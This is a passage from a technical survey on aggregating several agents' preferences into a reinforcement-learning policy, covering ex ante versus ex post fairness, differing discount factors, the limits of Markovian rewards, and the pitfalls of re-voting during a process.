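The theorem carries over to policies if we treat states as posts and actions as candidates, and if the policy cannot affect how often each state occurs. Rewards summed over such states always give separable preferences. For three or more posts, Benoît and Kornhauser build their counterexamples by giving each candidate points and adding them up, as rewards are added across states.

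However, the theorem covers only rules that use rankings. If the designer adds up the agents' rewards in each state and picks the action with the higher total, the resulting policy has the highest sum overall, so it is efficient. This works only if each agent's rewards have the same scale in every state. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 within each state would produce the majority result again.

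The loss from separate votes can be large. In one of Benoît and Kornhauser's examples, with two posts and three candidates for each, plurality voting elects a pair that every voter ranks seventh out of nine.

The problem is worse when actions affect which state comes next, because preferences are no longer separable. An agent may want the guard to cross from north to south only if the guard then stays in the south, so the agent has no fixed ranking of the actions at the north post. Benoît and Kornhauser construct an election with non-separable preferences in which four equal groups each vote for the two candidates in their favourite pair, and the two winners form the pair that every voter ranks last.

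### Expected and realised outcomes

Voting over whole policies avoids these losses, but it judges policies by expected returns. Economists call a judgement ex ante if it is based on people's prospects before random events occur, and ex post if it is based on what people actually get. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2016) reviews how the two approaches conflict, especially when equality matters.

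Hall and colleagues distinguish four criteria, which depend on whether the designer judges each stage or the total over time, and whether the costs are expected or realised. Their example is a task that must be done twice. Each time, the controller can assign it to one of two agents, who then bears a cost of 10, or split it, so that each agent bears a cost of 8. The designer wants to keep the larger of the two agents' costs low. Lower scores in the table are better, and stage scores are added up.

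| What the designer judges | Split both times | Agent 1, then agent 2 | New coin toss each time | One coin toss for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs at each stage | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Realised costs at each stage | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected total costs | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Realised total costs | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The 15 is the average of 20 and 10, because two independent tosses give both tasks to the same agent half the time, making the larger cost 20, and otherwise give each agent one task, making it 10. If the designer minimised the sum of the agents' costs instead of the larger cost, all four criteria would agree, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expected costs.

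All the voting rules in the earlier sections use only each agent's expected return, so they depend on expected totals. An occupancy measure contains enough information to evaluate these, and also to evaluate realised costs at each stage, where every state-action pair has a fixed social cost, such as 10 for assigning the task to one agent. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with a single reward function. Evaluating expected costs at each stage requires separate frequencies for every time step, so Hall and colleagues use one occupancy measure per step.

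Realised totals cannot be computed from frequencies. In both columns with coin tosses, each agent does the task with probability 1/2 at each stage, so the frequencies are identical, but the scores are 15 and 10 because the two stages are correlated differently. To control this correlation, a policy has to remember who did the task first.

Hall and colleagues provide this memory by adding each agent's accumulated cost to the state. The enlarged problem is still an MDP, but with ten agents and 100 possible totals for each, one original state could become $10^{20}$ states. The new occupancy polytope also has more dimensions, so return quantiles generally change and volumetric rules may select a different policy.

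#### Efficient for whom, and when?

Of the four criteria, only the one based on expected totals always respects a unanimous preference between policies. Judging realised costs at each stage favours splitting the task both times, which costs each agent 16, although both would prefer the coin tosses, which cost each an expected 10. Judging realised totals leads to the same mistake if the task is done only once, because splitting scores 8 and a coin toss scores 10, even though the toss has an expected cost of 5 for each agent.

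A criterion based on expected costs at each stage can also mislead. Suppose only agent 1 can do the first task alone, and only agent 2 can do the second alone. The criterion then splits both tasks, and each agent's cost is 16, because a cost at one stage cannot offset a cost at the other. If each agent did one task alone, each agent's cost would be 10.

But efficiency in expected returns guarantees little about how fair the actual outcome is. A single coin toss could decide which agent does both tasks. Each agent's expected cost would still be 10, and no policy could lower it for one without raising it for the other. In every run, however, one agent would incur a cost of 20 and the other none.

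The three-action example has the same ambiguity. The max-quantile rule plays $a$ 12 per cent of the time and $c$ otherwise. A designer could achieve these frequencies by randomly drawing one action at the start and repeating it forever, in which case agent 3 would get nothing in 12 per cent of runs. If the designer instead drew a new action at every step and the discount factor were close to 1, agent 3 would get about 0.79 in nearly every run.

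A designer who cares about equality faces this conflict under any criterion. If the group averages the welfare of realised outcomes, it follows expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that, if the group also respects the agents' unanimous preferences over expected returns, it must maximise a weighted sum of those returns. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) reaches a similar conclusion for rules that choose from convex sets of utility allocations. A Pareto optimal rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies a linearity condition, and either utilitarian or egalitarian if it instead satisfies a concavity condition and IIA. The linearity and concavity conditions both concern whether the group evaluates welfare before or after the uncertainty is resolved.

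Hall and colleagues show the practical differences by simulating a transit operator that divides up to four spare buses between a city and a suburb each day for a week. Demand in the city switches at random between moderate and high. The operator tries to maximise the smaller of the two zones' savings in waiting time. Judging realised savings day by day kept the zones equal each day, but both saved less over the week than under other criteria. When the operator judged expected savings, the zones were nearly equal in a typical week but far apart in a week of constantly high demand. Judging realised totals greatly reduced that gap, because the operator could compensate whichever zone had fallen behind.

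Expected totals remain the usual choice when there are many participants. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) applies a fairness function to the expected discounted returns of participants such as taxi drivers. If the drivers are interchangeable, the designer can simply maximise a combination of the platform's return and the drivers' average return, as long as the policy treats all drivers alike. Every driver then has the same expected return, though some will earn more than others in any particular run.

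### When agents discount the future differently

So far all agents have shared one discount factor. The occupancy polytope depends on this factor, which determines how much each visit counts. If a guard starts in the north and always crosses, the north post has a frequency of 2/3 when the discount factor is 1/2 and 0.53 when it is 0.9. The same policy therefore has different occupancy measures for agents with different discount factors, and no single polytope represents all their returns.

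*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, work and play. One objective values only play, at 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5. The other values only work, at 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. We can think of the objectives as two agents. The table adds up their discounted rewards, without the usual scaling by $1-\gamma$.

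| Plan | Sum of discounted rewards |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But the same calculation at the next step gives the same plan, so a group that recalculates at every step plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Relative utilitarianism has the same problem. On a 0-to-1 scale, playing three times and then always working gives the play agent 0.875 and the work agent 0.729, the highest possible sum. But if the group repeats the calculation at each step, it never starts work. Requiring the same action probabilities at every step would rule out such plans, but it would also reduce the returns the agents can achieve. For example, playing half the time gives each agent only 0.5. Policies that ignore the time can achieve every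 possible combination of expected returns when the agents share a discount factor, but not here, where their discount factors differ.

#### Why the conflict is unavoidable

Pitis shows that no choice of fixed weights solves the problem. The theorem requires the agents and the group to follow expected utility and to be dynamically consistent, meaning they rank future options now the same way they will later. The group must also be indifferent between two policies whenever all the agents are, and every agent must have some influence. If there are at least three policies that are not mixtures of one another, no rule can meet these conditions for all possible preferences.

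The central step is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum of the agents' values, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for two agents. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much better agent $i$ finds one way of continuing from tomorrow than another. Seen from today, each agent discounts this difference by its own factor $\gamma_i$, while dynamic consistency requires the group to discount the total by a single factor $\gamma_G$:

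$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma_G\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2).$$

If agent 2 is indifferent between the two continuations, then $\Delta_2 = 0$, so $\gamma_G = \gamma_1$. If agent 1 is indifferent, then $\gamma_G = \gamma_2$. Both equalities can hold only if the agents have the same discount factor.

Pitis proposes multiplying each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor after every step. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and working would add 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the group starts work as planned. The policy must store only one extra number per agent. But the group's reward now depends on more than the current state and action, and the impatient agent soon loses its influence. After ten steps, the weight on play is 0.3 per cent of the weight on work.

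Economists had reached similar results. In *Collective dynamic choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove that if people's time preferences differ at all, every Pareto efficient, non-dictatorial way of aggregating their utility functions is time-inconsistent. In laboratory experiments for the paper's 2011 draft, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group put extra weight on the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

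In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that Jackson and Yariv's impossibility result depends on a hidden assumption of time invariance, which means that the group ranks future options the same way at every date. Time consistency requires only that a plan that is best today remain best tomorrow. For weighted sums, Millner and Heal show that time invariance requires constant weights, while time consistency requires exactly the shrinking weights described above.

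They use a story to argue for consistency. Twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each an equal share. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent much more of hers than patient Bertha. A planner who still gave both sisters equal weight would now have a reason to transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, even though both had spent their shares as they wished.

The argument is weaker when later decisions affect people who had no say in the original plan. Pitis points out that under full consistency, the first period's preferences determine the entire future, and suggests gradually returning the weights to their current values. In one example, the agents slowly come to value occasional play. With a slow return, the group plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every ten steps. Under the first period's preferences, this plan is worth 3.16, close to the maximum of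 3.20.

Other proposals keep a single discount rate for the group but weaken a different condition. According to *Decreasing Impatience* (2021), a geometric mean of the agents' discount factors is the only method that satisfies IIA, time consistency and a Pareto condition that applies only to single rewards on a given date. With equal weights, factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give a group factor of about 0.67. Under this method, the group may overrule a unanimous preference between longer streams of rewards.

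*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) studies choices between prizes that arrive at random times. A group that respects unanimous preferences and maximises expected discounted utility must copy one agent's preferences. The paper avoids this dictatorship by averaging the agents' certainty equivalents, the fixed times they find as good as the random one. Suppose a prize arrives now or in two years with equal probability. An agent with an annual discount factor of 0.5 finds this as good as a certain wait of 0.68 years, and one with a factor of 0.9 as good as 0.95 years. With equal weights, the group treats it as equivalent to a certain wait of 0.81 years.

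### What a single reward function can express

Even if the agents share a discount factor, the designer may want to replace the voting rule with a single reward function, because standard reinforcement learning algorithms need one. A reward function is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a Markovian reward ranks all policies the same way as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also produces that ranking.

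This excludes volumetric Borda in most cases, because its ranking does not follow expected utility. In the three-action example, a mixture of $a$ and $b$ has the same Borda score as $b$. A reward function that ranked this mixture equal to $b$ would also have to rank $a$ equal to $b$, but $a$ has twice the Borda score of $b$. One exception is a polytope that is a line segment, where the Borda score is linear.

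The maximin rule has the same limitation. Skalse and Abate show that no Markovian reward reproduces its ranking unless the same agent is worst off, or tied for worst off, under every policy.

Making a particular policy optimal is much easier. Any deterministic policy that takes the same action whenever it visits a state is optimal for some Markovian reward. For example, a reward of 1 for $c$ and 0 for the other actions makes $c$, the Borda winner, optimal. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a test, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy in a complex environment. An algorithm that misses $c$ would get the same reward for $a$ and $b$, although Borda ranks $a$ far higher.

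The designer can avoid the problem by optimising over occupancy measures directly, as Alamdari and colleagues do, but then loses the use of dynamic programming, which solves an MDP by working backwards and choosing the best action in each state separately. Hall and colleagues explain that dynamic programming generally fails when a non-linear function is applied to total costs, because the best action in one state then depends on what the agents receive elsewhere.

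### Voting again later

The same dependence makes it risky to repeat a vote partway through the process. Suppose the first step is a choice between committing to $b$ for good and moving to a second state, where the policy can play $a$ or $c$ at every step. The first step gives no reward. The occupancy polytope is again a triangle, and the quantiles are the same as in the three-action example. Volumetric Borda therefore selects the policy that moves to the second state and always plays $c$.

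Once the process reaches the second state, $b$ is no longer available. If the designer runs volumetric Borda again, the remaining polytope is the segment from $a$ to $c$, and $a$ wins because two of the three agents prefer it. Agent 3 gets 0 instead of the 0.9 it expected under the original plan, and it could have had 1 if the group had committed to $b$. The plan fails even though no agent's preferences have changed and nothing unexpected has happened, because volumetric Borda violates contraction consistency and the passage of time removes options.

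Repeating a vote can also make every agent worse off. In the three-state example, suppose each state is equally likely at every step and all agents have a discount factor of 1/2. If the designer applies relative utilitarianism once, before the first state is known, the rule chooses right in every state and every agent gets 0.

If the designer waits until the process is in some state and rescales the returns from there, that state has a total frequency of 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each. Going left there lowers the losing agent's normalised return by 0.86 and raises the other two agents' by 0.5 each. The sum rises by 0.14, so the rule chooses left in the current state while planning to go right in the other two. When the process reaches one of those, the designer rescales the returns again, and the rule chooses left there too. The policy therefore always goes left, and each agent averages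 −1/3. This happens for any discount factor below about 0.64. With more patient agents, the current state matters less and the rule still chooses the original plan.

Many real controllers replan at every step and carry out only the first action of each plan. Hall and colleagues simulate this for households that share a power grid. A plan that minimises the largest total cost to any household gives one household no grid energy at first and compensates it later, but with replanning that compensation may never arrive. In another test, they reduced the capacity of a power line that served three households. The egalitarian plan spread the cost over all households, but under replanning the household with the greatest need bore a larger cost than if the controller had minimised the households' combined cost.

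One remedy is to vote once and keep the chosen policy. If the designer needs a reward function for later decisions, they can derive it from the weighted sum of returns that an efficient policy maximises, because a policy that maximises a fixed sum from the start also maximises it from every state it reaches. In the example with the early choice of $b$, the Borda winner maximises the equally weighted sum, and in the second state that sum is still higher for $c$ than for $a$, at 2.1 to 2. The designer must keep these weights instead of recalculating them. If the winner is a mixture, such as half $a$ and half $c$ under 0.9-approval, the weighted sum it maximises is the same for $a$ and $c$, so the designer must also record the mixture.
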